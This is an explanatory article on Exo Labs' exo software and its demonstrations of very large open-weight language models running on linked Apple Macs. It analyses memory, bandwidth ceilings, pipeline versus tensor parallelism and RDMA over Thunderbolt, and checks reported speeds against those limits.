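# Exo Labs' demonstrations of very large open-weight models on clusters of Apple computers

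## Exo Labs and what it takes to run a very large model at home

Exo Labs is a London start-up that develops exo, free software that joins several computers into one system for running large language models. Since July 2024, the company has publicly demonstrated a few linked Apple computers running models that normally need data-centre hardware, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and V3 from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The models are open-weight, which means their makers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run.

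Alex Cheema and Mohamed Baioumy founded Exo Labs in March 2024. Cheema had studied physics at Oxford and then built distributed systems for cryptocurrency firms. Baioumy holds an Oxford doctorate in AI and robotics, according to his CoinDesk conference biography. Cheema told VentureBeat that the project began when his machine-learning experiments ran slowly on an old MacBook and he wondered whether his spare devices and those of friends could share the work. The founders released exo in July 2024 under the GNU General Public License, which permits commercial use as long as the source code stays available. The project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub now shows about 47,000 stars, which are similar to bookmarks.

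Cheema told VentureBeat that he wanted "people to own their models and control what they're doing". As an example, he described asking a model whether his private messages held anything urgent, a question he would not send to a company's server. According to a write-up of a later talk, AI Engineer's *Frontier AI at Home* (2026), he also worries about being cut off, because a friend who tests computer security lost access to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT in the middle of such work. Cheema argues that publishing a model's parameters is not enough if running it takes a million dollars' worth of hardware. He also said that he still uses cloud models and that his own cluster gets little use. Exo Labs' website now advertises "Frontier models. On hardware you own." Here "frontier" can only mean the strongest open-weight models, since nobody outside the companies that make closed models can download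 those.

### Parameters, precision and memory

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce the next token, a computer runs the text so far through a long series of multiplications with the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion. The computer has to hold all of a model's parameters in working memory, because reading them from disk for every token would be far too slow.

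The memory needed to store a model's parameters is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At 16 bits, a common format for published models, each parameter occupies two bytes. Quantisation stores the parameters in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4.

| Model | 16 bits (2 bytes) | 8 bits (1 byte) | 4 bits (half a byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |
| DeepSeek V3 671B | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |

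An ordinary laptop has 8 or 16 GB of memory. *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* (Benazir and Lin, 2025) gives a range of 24 to 48 GB for consumer graphics cards, so even the smallest entry in the table would fill nine of the 24 GB cards. The 16-bit version of Llama is too big even for a professional server with eight 80 GB data-centre GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic), according to *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used two servers for it.

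The table slightly understates the 4-bit and 8-bit sizes because quantised formats store scaling factors alongside the shortened numbers. For example, one nominally 2-bit format that Benazir and Lin tested averages 2.62 bits per parameter.

Quantisation also reduces quality somewhat, though it is hard to say by how much. Meta compared automatic quality scores for 100,000 answers from the 16-bit and 8-bit versions of Llama 405B and found hardly any difference. But without a cap on the scaling factors, the 8-bit model occasionally produced corrupted answers, a problem that standard benchmarks did not reveal. Zhang and colleagues cite human votes on LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, in which the 8-bit version scored slightly lower for coding than the original (1,277 against 1,293). Neither comparison goes below 8 bits, however, and Exo's early demonstrations of Llama 405B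 and DeepSeek V3 used 4. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, report that good methods get down to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy, though that does not establish how much any particular model loses. Going to 4 bits is a smaller reduction for DeepSeek V3 than for Llama, since DeepSeek did much of its training in 8-bit arithmetic.

### Prefill and decode

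A computer running a language model answers a request in two phases, prefill and decode, which strain different parts of the machine. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The user sees no output during this phase, and the wait is called the time to first token. During decode, the computer writes the answer one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it.

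Using a parameter for one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. During prefill of a 1,000-token prompt, the computer can read each parameter from memory once and use it a thousand times, so its computing power limits the speed. During decode for a single user, it must read each parameter again for every token, and the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. The speed is then limited by memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes per second that the chip can read from memory.

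Exo Labs' *NVIDIA DGX Spark™ + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* illustrates the split with the small Llama 3.1 8B, run at 16 bits with a prompt of 8,192 tokens on two desktop machines. The Mac Studio, with Apple's M3 Ultra chip, performs about 26 trillion operations per second and reads 819 GB per second. Nvidia's DGX Spark has nearly four times the computing power, about 100 trillion operations per second, but a third of the bandwidth, 273 GB per second. The Spark finished prefill in 1.47 seconds and the Mac in 5.57, but the Spark then took 2.87 seconds to write 32 tokens, compared with 0.85 for the Mac. The prefill times are close to a simple estimate. Processing 8,192 tokens with eight billion parameters, at two operations per parameter for each token, takes 131 trillion operations, or about five seconds of work for the Mac.

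The key-value cache also needs memory, and it grows with every token. Llama 405B needs about half a megabyte per token at 16 bits, calculated using Patel and Singh's formula and Benazir and Lin's layer sizes. That is about 2 GB for a 4,000-token conversation and about 68 GB for the model's full 128,000-token window. DeepSeek V3 stores a much smaller, compressed cache.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

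Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means it uses every parameter to produce every token. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many layers contain a large number of small sub-networks called experts. For each token, such a layer scores every expert, runs only the few with the highest scores (plus any shared experts, which always run) and adds up their weighted outputs. DeepSeek reports in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that each token uses 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters, or about 5.5 per cent, known as the active parameters.

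The selection of experts depends on the text and changes from token to token, so the computer cannot load only the right ones in advance and has to keep all 671 billion parameters in memory. At 4 bits, DeepSeek V3 occupies 336 GB, but the chip reads only 18.5 GB of parameters per token. Llama 405B occupies 203 GB, and the chip reads all of it for every token. DeepSeek's model therefore needs two thirds more memory than Meta's, but the chip reads about one eleventh as much data per token.

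### The bandwidth ceiling

A limit on decode speed follows directly. To write one token for one user, the chip must read every active parameter at least once, and it cannot read faster than its bandwidth allows. So:

decode speed ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

Patel and Singh state this bound for dense models, dividing by the size of the whole model. For a mixture-of-experts model, the divisor is the size of the active parameters.

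A hypothetical computer with plenty of memory and a bandwidth of 400 GB per second, running a dense model of 100 billion parameters at 4 bits, must read 50 GB for each token, so it can generate at most 8 tokens per second. At 8 bits the limit drops to 4. A mixture-of-experts model with the same total size but 10 billion active parameters would need the same amount of memory, but its limit at 4 bits would be 80 tokens per second.

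Splitting the dense model between two such computers adds memory but doesn't necessarily add speed. If the first computer reads its 25 GB and then passes its results to the second, which reads the other 25 GB, a token still takes an eighth of a second and the ceiling stays at 8 tokens per second. If both read their halves at the same time, the ceiling doubles to 16, but the time they spend exchanging results begins to matter a great deal.

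Real machines run slower than the limit, some of them much slower. Chen (2026) timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia GPUs in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*. With one of the models and a short context, the slow L4 reached 81 per cent of its limit and the fast H100 only 27 per cent. Chen traced part of the H100's shortfall to the time the processor spends launching many small programs on the GPU for each token. This overhead takes up a larger share of the time on a faster chip. Recording the launches once and replaying them sped up the H100 by 26 per cent but the L4 by only 3 per cent.

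Apple's chips come fairly close to their theoretical top speed at 16 bits. On an M2 Ultra, which reads 800 GB per second, Benazir and Lin measured 4.87 tokens per second with the dense Llama 70B. The model takes up 141 GB at that precision, which limits the speed to 5.7. At 4 bits the limit rises fourfold, to about 23, but the measured speed rose only to 13.5. The format they used averages somewhat more than 4 bits, and the chip has to unpack the shortened numbers before multiplying with them. One version of the model at under 2 bits per parameter ran slower than another that was more than 50 per cent larger. Quantisation therefore saves memory much more reliably than it saves time. Software also affects speed. Cheema reported in the 2026 talk that one recent model, Qwen 3.5, ran about 50 per cent slower on Apple chips than his team's theory predicted, and that merging GPU programs that didn't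 need to be separate recovered 30 per cent.

A single request can exceed the limit only through speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, so one reading of the parameters can yield more than one token. Otherwise, a published speed above the limit is usually the combined speed of several requests.

### Why Macs suit a single user

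In a typical desktop PC, the graphics card has its own fast memory, separate from the main memory and much smaller. Apple's M-series chips have unified memory, a single pool shared by the processor and the graphics processor. Benazir and Lin put the usable share at roughly three quarters. An M2 Ultra offers up to 192 GB, and the M3 Ultra Mac Studio offers up to 512 GB, which is enough for DeepSeek V3 at 4 bits. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has only 32 GB but reads it about twice as fast.

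Exo argues for Apple hardware partly because of this capacity and partly because of its ratio of memory bandwidth to computing power. Exo Labs' *Running DeepSeek V3 671B on M4 Mac Mini Cluster* compares the M4 Max, a laptop and desktop chip with 546 GB per second of bandwidth and about 34 trillion operations per second, with Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 1,008 GB per second and about 330 trillion. It gives the ratio as 8.02 for the Apple chip and 1.52 for the Nvidia card, and concludes that Apple's hardware suits single-user decode better.

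Exo converts operations into bytes but labels the result gigabytes per second instead of terabytes, so both ratios are a thousand times too high. The M4 Max still leads by a factor of about five, but the correction changes what one can infer from that lead. The M4 Max can perform 62 operations for every byte it reads and the RTX 4090 can perform 327, while single-user decode at 16 bits needs only about one, so both chips spend nearly all their time waiting for memory. The RTX 4090 has almost twice the bandwidth and should therefore be faster with any model that fits into its 24 GB. The ratio shows that a Mac's buyer pays for less idle computing power, not that the Mac is fast. Memory capacity seems a much better argument for the Mac.

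Benazir and Lin's tests support this. With Llama 8B, which fits easily on either machine, the M2 Ultra took 1.1 to 2 times as long per token as a single RTX A6000, a 48 GB workstation card. Llama 70B at 16 bits didn't fit in the 96 GB of two A6000s, so part of it had to go in the PC's main memory, and the PC generated only 1.14 tokens per second, compared with 4.87 on the M2 Ultra. PCs slow down less with mixture-of-experts models, because software can leave the experts in main memory and keep the constantly used layers on the card, as *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

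Macs are much less appealing when several people share one. A cloud provider processes many requests together, so each read of the parameters serves all of them and less computing power sits idle. By the figures above, an M4 Max would run out of spare computing power at around 62 simultaneous requests and an RTX 4090 at around 327. Macs are also slow at prefill, even for one user. With Llama 70B at 4 bits and a 2,048-token prompt, the M2 Ultra processed 122 tokens per second and a single A6000 processed 431. At the Mac's rate, a user who pastes in a 10,000-token document waits well over a minute for the first word of the answer.

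## The first demonstrations, 2024 to early 2025

The first versions of exo divided a model among machines by pipeline parallelism. A language model is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Exo cut the stack into blocks of consecutive layers and gave each machine one block. By default, the size of each block was proportional to the machine's memory. Llama 70B has 80 layers, for example, so in a cluster of two Macs with 64 GB and 16 GB, the first would get 64 layers and the second 16.

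To generate a token, the first machine runs its layers and sends the result to the second, which runs its own layers and passes its result on. The last machine produces the new token and returns it to the first, which then starts on the next token.

Very little data travels between the machines. The parameters stay where they are, and only the output of a block's last layer moves on, which is a few thousand numbers. Commenters pointed this out in a July 2024 discussion of exo on the programmers' forum Hacker News, after one person calculated that a billion values might have to cross the home network for every token. Cheema put the output at 8 to 10 kilobytes for Llama 3 8B and about 32 for the 70B model. An ordinary 10-gigabit network cable carries 32 kilobytes in about 26 microseconds, so its capacity hardly matters. Latency, the fixed delay before a message arrives, matters more, and Cheema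 gave it as the reason for starting with local networks instead of the internet.

### Why extra machines did not speed up an answer

Because each machine has to wait for the one before it, their times add up:

time per token = (GB read by machine 1 ÷ its bandwidth) + (GB read by machine 2 ÷ its bandwidth) + … + delays between machines

With identical Macs, the bandwidth ceiling for a single request is therefore that of one machine, however many there are in the ring.

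A cluster of unequal machines can be slower than its fastest machine alone. Suppose two Macs share a 40 GB model equally, and one reads 400 GB per second while the other, older Mac reads 100. The first needs 50 milliseconds for its half and the second needs 200, so together they write at most 4 tokens per second. The faster Mac could write 10 if the whole model fitted into its memory. Exo assigned layers by memory, not speed, so a slow machine with a lot of memory got a large share of the work. Exo Labs warned users that adding weaker devices would slow down individual requests.

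The company published measurements of the effect in Exo Labs' *Transparent Benchmarks*, using the small Llama 3.2 3B on Mac Minis' M4 Pro chips:

| Machines | One request | Several requests, added together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3 tokens/s | 49.3 tokens/s |
| 2 | 44.4 tokens/s | 95.7 tokens/s |
| 3 | 39.7 tokens/s | 108.8 tokens/s |

The middle column works out to 20.3, 22.5 and then 25.2 milliseconds per token, so each additional machine added about 2.5 milliseconds. That delay is noticeable for a small model but trivial for one that takes half a second per token. The right-hand column rises because one machine can start on a second request while the next is still processing the first. This helps with summarising a pile of documents, but not when somebody is waiting for one answer.

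The programmer antirez gives the same account of splitting layers across Macs, but adds that it can make prefill faster. The software can cut a long prompt into pieces, so the first machine can process the second piece while the second machine works on the first. Decode can't benefit from this, because work on the next token can't start until the current one has passed through every machine.

### Llama 405B on two MacBooks

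Before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, Cheema wrote on X that "2 MacBooks and 1 Mac Studio will do the job". He soon ran the model on two MacBook Pros alone, and by 31 July a Chinese-language blog post, *三台Mac Studio跑模型* (2024) ("Running models on three Mac Studios"), described his post about it as viral. VentureBeat later reported a speed of more than 5 tokens per second on two M3 machines, but not the model's numerical precision or the prompt length.

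That figure is hard to believe. The best M3 MacBook Pro has the M3 Max chip, with at most 128 GB of memory and 400 GB per second of bandwidth, according to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. Two of them hold 256 GB, too little for the 8-bit version of the model. At 4 bits, the parameters take up 203 GB and the ceiling is 2 tokens per second. The 4-bit files that the Chinese blogger used for Llama 70B came to 39.7 GB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter including scaling factors. At that rate, Llama 405B needs 228 GB and the ceiling drops to about 1.8 tokens per second.

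Another setup seems unlikely to explain a speed of 5 tokens per second. Stronger quantisation would have to shrink the model to 80 GB, or 1.6 bits per parameter, which would probably damage it badly. Running two requests at once, one on each MacBook, would at best double the total to about 4. Speculative decoding can beat the ceiling in principle, but exo's feature list from that July doesn't include it, and the gain would have to be very large. SomeOddCodeGuy's *Running Llama 3.1 405b q6 and Command-A 111b Q8 on M3 Ultra* reports a later test of Llama 405B at 6 bits with about 12,000 tokens of context. In that test, speculative decoding raised the speed only from 1.25 to 1.53 tokens per second on a single Mac Studio, which has twice the bandwidth of an M3 Max.

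The most likely explanation is that exo's speed display counted something other than decode speed for one request. An outside user's results also support this. In August 2024, the same Chinese blogger got the 4-bit Llama 405B running on three Mac Studios, each with an M2 Ultra chip and 192 GB of memory, and described it in *三台Mac Studio等于4块H100?* ("Do three Mac Studios equal four H100s?"). No suitable 4-bit version had been available to download, so he downloaded the full 16-bit files, converted them and changed exo's code to load them. His attempts with two machines kept failing. With three, he first saw 4 tokens per second, then 7.3 after adjusting the network.

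The M2 Ultra reads 800 GB per second, so the pipeline ceiling for this setup is 3.9 tokens per second, or 3.5 with the scaling factors. The first result is slightly above the ceiling, and the second is about twice as high. Network improvements can't explain this, because the ceiling already assumes that messages between the machines take no time.

He also ran the model on four Nvidia H100 data-centre cards with different software, Ollama, which reported the same 7.3 tokens per second. But the H100s looked faster in his videos. He suspected that Ollama and exo's interface calculated speed differently, which seems right to me.

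The cards' specifications support his suspicion. This version of the H100 reads about 2,000 GB per second, two and a half times as much as an M2 Ultra, so a tie would be surprising. His earlier tests also gave odd results. Llama 8B slowed down by about 30 per cent with each added Mac, as expected, but Llama 70B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large ran faster on two Macs than on one, although both fitted easily on a single machine. The results also varied between runs, which he put down to exo sometimes using the slower of two network connections. A miscount in the interface would explain the speeds above the ceiling, though nobody seems to have confirmed one.

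### Four Mac Minis, then eight

In November 2024, Cheema moved on to Apple's new Mac Minis. VentureBeat reported that a cluster of four M4 Minis and a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip ran Alibaba's coding model Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B at 18 tokens per second. The maximum speed of such a mixed cluster depends on how many of the model's layers each machine holds, which VentureBeat did not report.

The better-known result is 8 tokens per second with Nemotron 70B, Nvidia's retrained version of Llama 3.1 70B. According to heise's *Local AI*, it came from four Minis with the faster M4 Pro chip, linked by Thunderbolt 5 cables that carry 80 gigabits per second. The M4 Pro reads memory at 273 GB per second, and a 70B model at 4 bits takes up 35 GB, so the pipeline ceiling is 7.8 tokens per second. A result of 8 would mean that the cluster lost no time, so it is as doubtful as the MacBook figure.

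Cheema told his followers that such a setup might eventually reach 30 tokens per second at 4 bits. That is close to 31, four times the pipeline ceiling, which four Minis could reach if they all read their parts of the model at the same time. Exo could not yet do this for a single request. *Transparent Benchmarks* still listed tensor parallelism, the method that makes it possible, as something the company was exploring.

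Exo Labs documented its next demonstration much better. Around the end of 2024, it connected eight M4 Pro Mac Minis with 64 GB each, 512 GB in all, and ran three models at 4 bits. The measured speeds and times to first token in the table below are from Exo Labs, and the other columns are calculated from the chip's bandwidth and the nominal size of the parameters.

| Model | Read per token | Ceiling | Measured speed | Share of ceiling | Time to first token |
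|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 671B | 18.5 GB | 14.8 tokens/s | 5.37 tokens/s | 36% | 2.91 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35 GB | 7.8 tokens/s | 3.89 tokens/s | 50% | 3.14 s |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 203 GB | 1.3 tokens/s | 0.88 tokens/s | 65% | 29.71 s |

All three speeds are below their ceilings. DeepSeek V3, the largest model, was the fastest because it is a mixture-of-experts model, so the Minis had to read only about half as much data per token as for Llama 70B. Exo Labs gave the same explanation.

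DeepSeek generated tokens 1.4 times as fast as Llama 70B, less than the 1.9 times that their speed ceilings suggest. Reading the active parameters takes at least 68 milliseconds per token for DeepSeek and 128 for Llama 70B, but the cluster took 186 and 257. The excess is about 120 to 130 milliseconds for both models, which suggests that much of it had little to do with the amount of data. Going by the small-model benchmark, seven extra machines should have added only about 17 milliseconds. The rest may have come from software overhead, which slows DeepSeek proportionally more because it reads less data per token.

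The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged Llama 70B, which would have fitted on one 64 GB Mini. Running it on eight added delays without any benefit. If a single Mini came as close to its ceiling as the M2 Ultra did in Benazir and Lin's 4-bit test, it would generate about 4.6 tokens per second, still slightly slower than DeepSeek.

The times to first token are harder to interpret because Exo Labs did not give the length of the prompt. DeepSeek does about half as much arithmetic per token as Llama 70B, which should shorten the wait, but it has to read more weights. Different tokens need different experts, so all but very short prompts use most of them. Reading all 336 GB once, one machine after another, takes 1.2 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds for Llama 70B's weights.

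Exo Labs' result on the eight Minis, 0.88 tokens per second for Llama 405B, is also a check on the MacBook demonstration. An M3 Max has about one and a half times the memory bandwidth of an M4 Pro, so that result corresponds to about 1.3 tokens per second on two MacBooks, roughly a quarter of the speed in VentureBeat's article.

### DeepSeek R1 on two Mac Studios

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It has the same size and structure as V3 but writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, so decode speed matters more. At 5 tokens per second, a user would wait more than three minutes for 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

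R1 could also run on several Macs without exo. On 22 January, the programmer Willison (2025) linked to Awni Hannun's instructions for doing this with MLX, Apple's open-source machine-learning framework, which exo also uses on Macs. The 4-bit version needed about 450 GB of memory in total, which three M2 Ultra Mac Studios with 192 GB each could provide.

Two months later, Apple's new M3 Ultra Mac Studio offered 512 GB of memory in one machine. Apple provided Cheema with two, and within a day he had linked them by Thunderbolt 5 and was running the full R1, according to the technology writer Gruber (2025). *Can Apple's M3 Ultra Mac Studio Run Full‑Scale DeepSeek R1*, a second-hand report in Java Tech Enthusiast that links to Cheema's post on X, gives the speed as 11 tokens per second at 8 bits, with a theoretical maximum of about 20.

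This result is physically plausible. At 8 bits, generating each token requires reading 37 GB from memory, and the M3 Ultra's bandwidth of 819 GB per second limits it to 22 tokens per second. The pair ran at half that speed, so there was probably room for improvement. Lobsterpack's *Exo turns a stack of Macs into one AI supercomputer* reports that Ivan Fioravanti reached 18.6 tokens per second, also at 8 bits on two M3 Ultras, with a short context of 442 tokens.

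A single Mac Studio could do better still at lower precision. The YouTuber Dave Lee ran R1 at 4 bits on one 512 GB machine at 17 to 18 tokens per second, according to MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M3 Ultra Runs Massive DeepSeek R1 AI Model Locally*. The model took up 404 GB, and Lee had to manually raise the graphics memory limit to 448 GB. MacStories' *Testing DeepSeek R1-0528 on the M3 Ultra Mac Studio* reports a similar speed, 15.74 tokens per second, for an updated version of R1 on one such machine. The tester had to cut the context window to 8,192 tokens because larger settings ran into memory limits.

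Lee's single Mac was about 60 per cent faster than Cheema's two. It read roughly half as much data for each token, and Cheema's second machine did not shorten the reading time because the two ran as a pipeline. Cheema needed the second Mac to hold the 671 GB 8-bit version, whose precision is close to that in which DeepSeek trained the model.

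## Faster links between the Macs, from late 2025

A second Mac can shorten the time per token only if both machines work on the same token at once. Tensor parallelism does this by splitting every layer of the model across all the machines, whereas a pipeline gives each machine a block of whole layers.

Most of the work in a layer consists of multiplying the token's internal representation, a list of a few thousand numbers, by large tables of parameters. With four Macs, each stores a quarter of every table. All four start from the same list and multiply it by their own quarter, so each reads only a quarter of the data. But each Mac then has only part of the result, and none can continue until they have exchanged their parts and combined them. This happens twice per layer, once after the attention step, which relates the token to the earlier text, and once after the feed-forward step, where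 a mixture-of-experts model has its experts. So, roughly:

time per token = GB read ÷ (number of Macs × bandwidth) + synchronisations × time for each + work that does not divide

Over ordinary links, synchronisation time cancelled out the gain from adding Macs. Cheema gave the arithmetic in his 2026 talk, according to AI Engineer. A model with 60 layers needs 120 synchronisations per token, which take 36 milliseconds at the old delay of about 0.3 milliseconds between Macs. Suppose that one Mac needs 50 milliseconds per token, all of it for reading parameters. Four Macs would cut the reading to 12.5 milliseconds, but synchronisation would bring the total to 48.5. Two Macs would take 61 milliseconds, which is slower than one.

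A faster cable would not have helped, because the messages are tiny. DeepSeek V3 represents each token by 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits. Thunderbolt 5 cables carry 50 to 60 gigabits per second in practice (Geerling, 2025, *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*), so sending 14 kilobytes takes about 2 microseconds. Nearly all of the 300 microseconds was latency. *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) explains that two Macs joined by Thunderbolt behaved as if they were on a fast Ethernet network, and every message had to pass through the processor and the network controller.

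### RDMA over Thunderbolt

Apple removed most of the delay in sending data between Macs in macOS 26.2, released in December 2025. The feature, RDMA (remote direct memory access) over Thunderbolt, copies data straight from one Mac's memory into another's and skips most of the work the processor and operating system used to do.

Apple's *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX* (2026) describes a library called JACCL, which uses RDMA to combine partial results across the machines. MLX uses JACCL to run a split model, and Exo relies on MLX for both the calculations and the communication between Macs. Much of the speed-up therefore comes from Apple's code. Exo itself finds the machines, chooses how to divide the model among them and starts it.

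Geerling puts the delay at under 50 microseconds, down from 300, while Cheema says it fell about a hundredfold, to single-digit microseconds. The two figures are compatible, since Geerling gives only an upper limit. At 50 microseconds, 120 synchronisations would take 6 milliseconds per token. At Cheema's figure, they would take about 1 millisecond or less.

The wiring limits the size of a cluster. For the lowest latency, every Mac needs a direct cable to every other, or six cables for four Macs, and Geerling knew of no Thunderbolt 5 switch that could replace them. He had seen clusters of no more than four Macs, but Apple told him that five ports on each Mac Studio support RDMA, which is enough in principle to connect six. Apple's library can also use a ring, in which each Mac connects only to its two neighbours. A ring makes larger clusters easier to wire but adds latency, because messages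 between distant machines pass through the ones in between.

Exo Labs also says that all the cables must support Thunderbolt 5, that all the Macs should run exactly the same version of macOS, and that the port next to the Ethernet socket does not work for RDMA. At Cheema's talk, an audience member added a MacBook to the cluster with a single cable. It joined, but could not use RDMA because its owner had not switched the feature on, and it was linked to only one of the other Macs anyway.

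### Kimi K2 Thinking and exo 1.0

Apple showed the feature to journalists in November 2025, before the macOS update came out. The demonstration used Kimi K2 Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. The model, which Moonshot published at 4 bits, takes up more than 600 GB, too much for any single Mac. According to heise online's *AI Cluster*, the cluster consisted of four M3 Ultra Mac Studios with 512 GB each.

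Engadget's *You can turn a cluster of Macs into an AI supercomputer* reports that the cluster ran the model in an early version of exo 1.0 and drew less than 500 watts, about a tenth of what a typical GPU cluster uses. Engadget doesn't give the speed, so these figures don't show how much energy the cluster used per token. Weinbach estimates that a server with Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips would use 50 times as much power as a four-Mac cluster but produce at least 50 times as many tokens. With enough users to keep it busy, the server would therefore use no more energy per token than the Macs.

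Exo 1.0 followed on 18 December, now under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Geerling and Weinbach published their tests the same day. Apple had supplied each of them with four M3 Ultra Mac Studios, two with 512 GB of memory and two with 256 GB, which gave each tester 1.5 TB in total.

Weinbach ran Kimi K2 Thinking at about 25 tokens per second. The first token took about two seconds, and power draw peaked below 450 watts. He writes that the model would run at 5 tokens per second over a standard connection. The difference is 160 milliseconds per token, or about 1.3 milliseconds for each of roughly 120 synchronisations. That is four times the delay in Cheema's example, but it is plausible because four machines may need several messages in a row to combine their results.

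The fivefold gain applies only to tensor parallelism. People with ordinary links would have used a pipeline instead, since it needs far fewer messages. Geerling got 18.5 tokens per second running the same model on two Macs with llama.cpp, a free program that gives each machine a block of layers and doesn't support RDMA. Exo with RDMA reached 21.6 on two Macs, only 17 per cent more.

### Geerling's tests on one, two and four Macs

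Geerling compared exo and llama.cpp on three mixture-of-experts models. AppleInsider lists the speeds from his charts but not the prompt lengths. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B has 22 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek V3.1 is an update of V3 with the same structure.

| Model and software | One Mac | Two Macs | Four Macs | Speed-up, one to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, exo | 19.5 tokens/s | 26.2 tokens/s | 31.9 tokens/s | 1.64 |
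| Qwen3 235B, llama.cpp | 20.4 tokens/s | 17.2 tokens/s | 15.2 tokens/s | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, exo | 21.1 tokens/s | 27.8 tokens/s | 32.5 tokens/s | 1.54 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, exo | does not fit | 21.6 tokens/s | 28.3 tokens/s | – |

As Geerling added Macs, Qwen3 sped up each time with exo but slowed down with llama.cpp, just as small models had in exo's early pipelines. He was the first outside tester to publish results in which adding Macs clearly made a very large model answer a single user faster.

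The gains Geerling measured are well below those Exo Labs advertises, though. The company says two devices can run a model up to 1.8 times as fast as one, and four up to 3.2 times as fast, but doesn't specify the model. The same page reproduces Geerling's charts. The two models he tested that fit on one Mac ran 1.3 times as fast on two Macs and about 1.6 times as fast on four. Kimi K2 Thinking ran 1.3 times as fast on four Macs as on two.

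The times per token suggest that adding Macs could not reduce about half of the time a single Mac needed. Qwen3 took 51.3 milliseconds per token on one Mac and 38.2 on two, a saving of 13.1. If the second Mac halved the time for the work that can be divided, that work took 26.2 milliseconds on one Mac, and the other 25.1 milliseconds did not shrink. Four Macs should then need 31.6 milliseconds, and Geerling's result works out to 31.3. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives 22.8 milliseconds for work that can be divided and about 24.5 for work that can't. The predicted time on four Macs is 30.3 milliseconds, and the measured time was 30.8.

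Three measurements per model are not many, but the part of the time per token that the Macs split between them also matches the time needed to read the parameters. Exo Labs says that Qwen3 ran at 8 bits, so each token required reading 22 GB, which takes an M3 Ultra 27 milliseconds.

The remaining 25 milliseconds or so probably come from launching many small programs on the graphics processor for every token, choosing the experts, and calculations that each Mac has to repeat. Cheema's team had found this kind of overhead with Qwen 3.5. Network delay can't be the main cause, because the same 25 milliseconds occur on a single Mac, which doesn't need the network. If none of this time could be removed, even an unlimited number of M3 Ultras would reach only about 40 tokens per second with either model.

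### Was DeepSeek running at 8 bits?

Exo Labs labels Geerling's DeepSeek test as 8-bit, which can't be right for the single Mac. At 8 bits the parameters alone take up 671 GB, and the largest machine had 512 GB. A 4-bit version fits, as Dave Lee had shown with R1 earlier in the year.

All three of Geerling's results look like 4-bit results. The 8-bit version would have fitted on two or four Macs, so he could in theory have switched to it for those runs, but the speeds make this unlikely. At 8 bits, an M3 Ultra needs 45 milliseconds to read DeepSeek's 37 GB of active parameters, so going from two Macs to four should have saved about 11 milliseconds per token. The measured saving was 5.2 milliseconds, close to the 5.6 expected at 4 bits.

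The precision affects any comparison with older demonstrations. Cheema's 11 tokens per second for R1 on two Mac Studios in March 2025 came from an 8-bit model, so the difference between 11 and 27.8 does not measure the effect of RDMA. The fairer comparison is with single Macs running DeepSeek at 4 bits, which had reached 16 to 18 tokens per second. Four Macs with RDMA roughly doubled that, but part of the improvement came from better software, since Geerling's single Mac reached 21.1.

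### Why dense models gain more

Tensor parallelism divides the reading of parameters among the machines, so it helps most when reading takes up most of the time. A mixture-of-experts model reads few parameters for its size, but the number of synchronisations it needs depends on how many layers it has, not on how many parameters are active. Each expert is also a small network, so splitting it four ways may leave each graphics processor with too little work to stay busy.

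Llama 3.1 405B would be a much better candidate. At 4 bits, the model takes up 203 GB, which one M3 Ultra would read in 248 milliseconds and four together would read in 62. With 25 milliseconds of fixed overhead, the time per token would fall from 273 to 87 milliseconds, a speed-up of 3.1. Llama has about twice as many layers as DeepSeek, which might double the overhead, but the speed-up would still be about 2.7. Exo Labs' figure of 3.2 is believable for a model of this kind.

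Apple demonstrated the effect on a smaller scale in June 2026, when four M3 Ultras generated text with Qwen 3.6 27B, a dense model, nearly three times as fast as one. DeepSeek V3.1 has 25 times as many parameters in total. But if Qwen ran at the 16 bits of its published files, each token required reading 54 GB, almost three times as much as with DeepSeek at 4 bits.

Most of the largest open-weight models now use mixtures of experts. They need the memory of extra Macs most but gain the least speed from them. The dense Llama 405B would speed up the most, but even a threefold gain on four M3 Ultras would bring it to only about 11 tokens per second.

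### From GLM-5.1 to Apple's own clusters

At the AI Engineer Europe conference in 2026, Cheema demonstrated GLM-5.1, a model with 754 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai, on four 512 GB Mac Studios. His team had converted it for MLX the day before. The demonstration used a 4-bit version of almost 400 GB, split across the machines by tensor parallelism with RDMA, and each Mac used about 112 GB of memory. The model could just about have fitted on one machine, so the extra Macs were mainly for speed.

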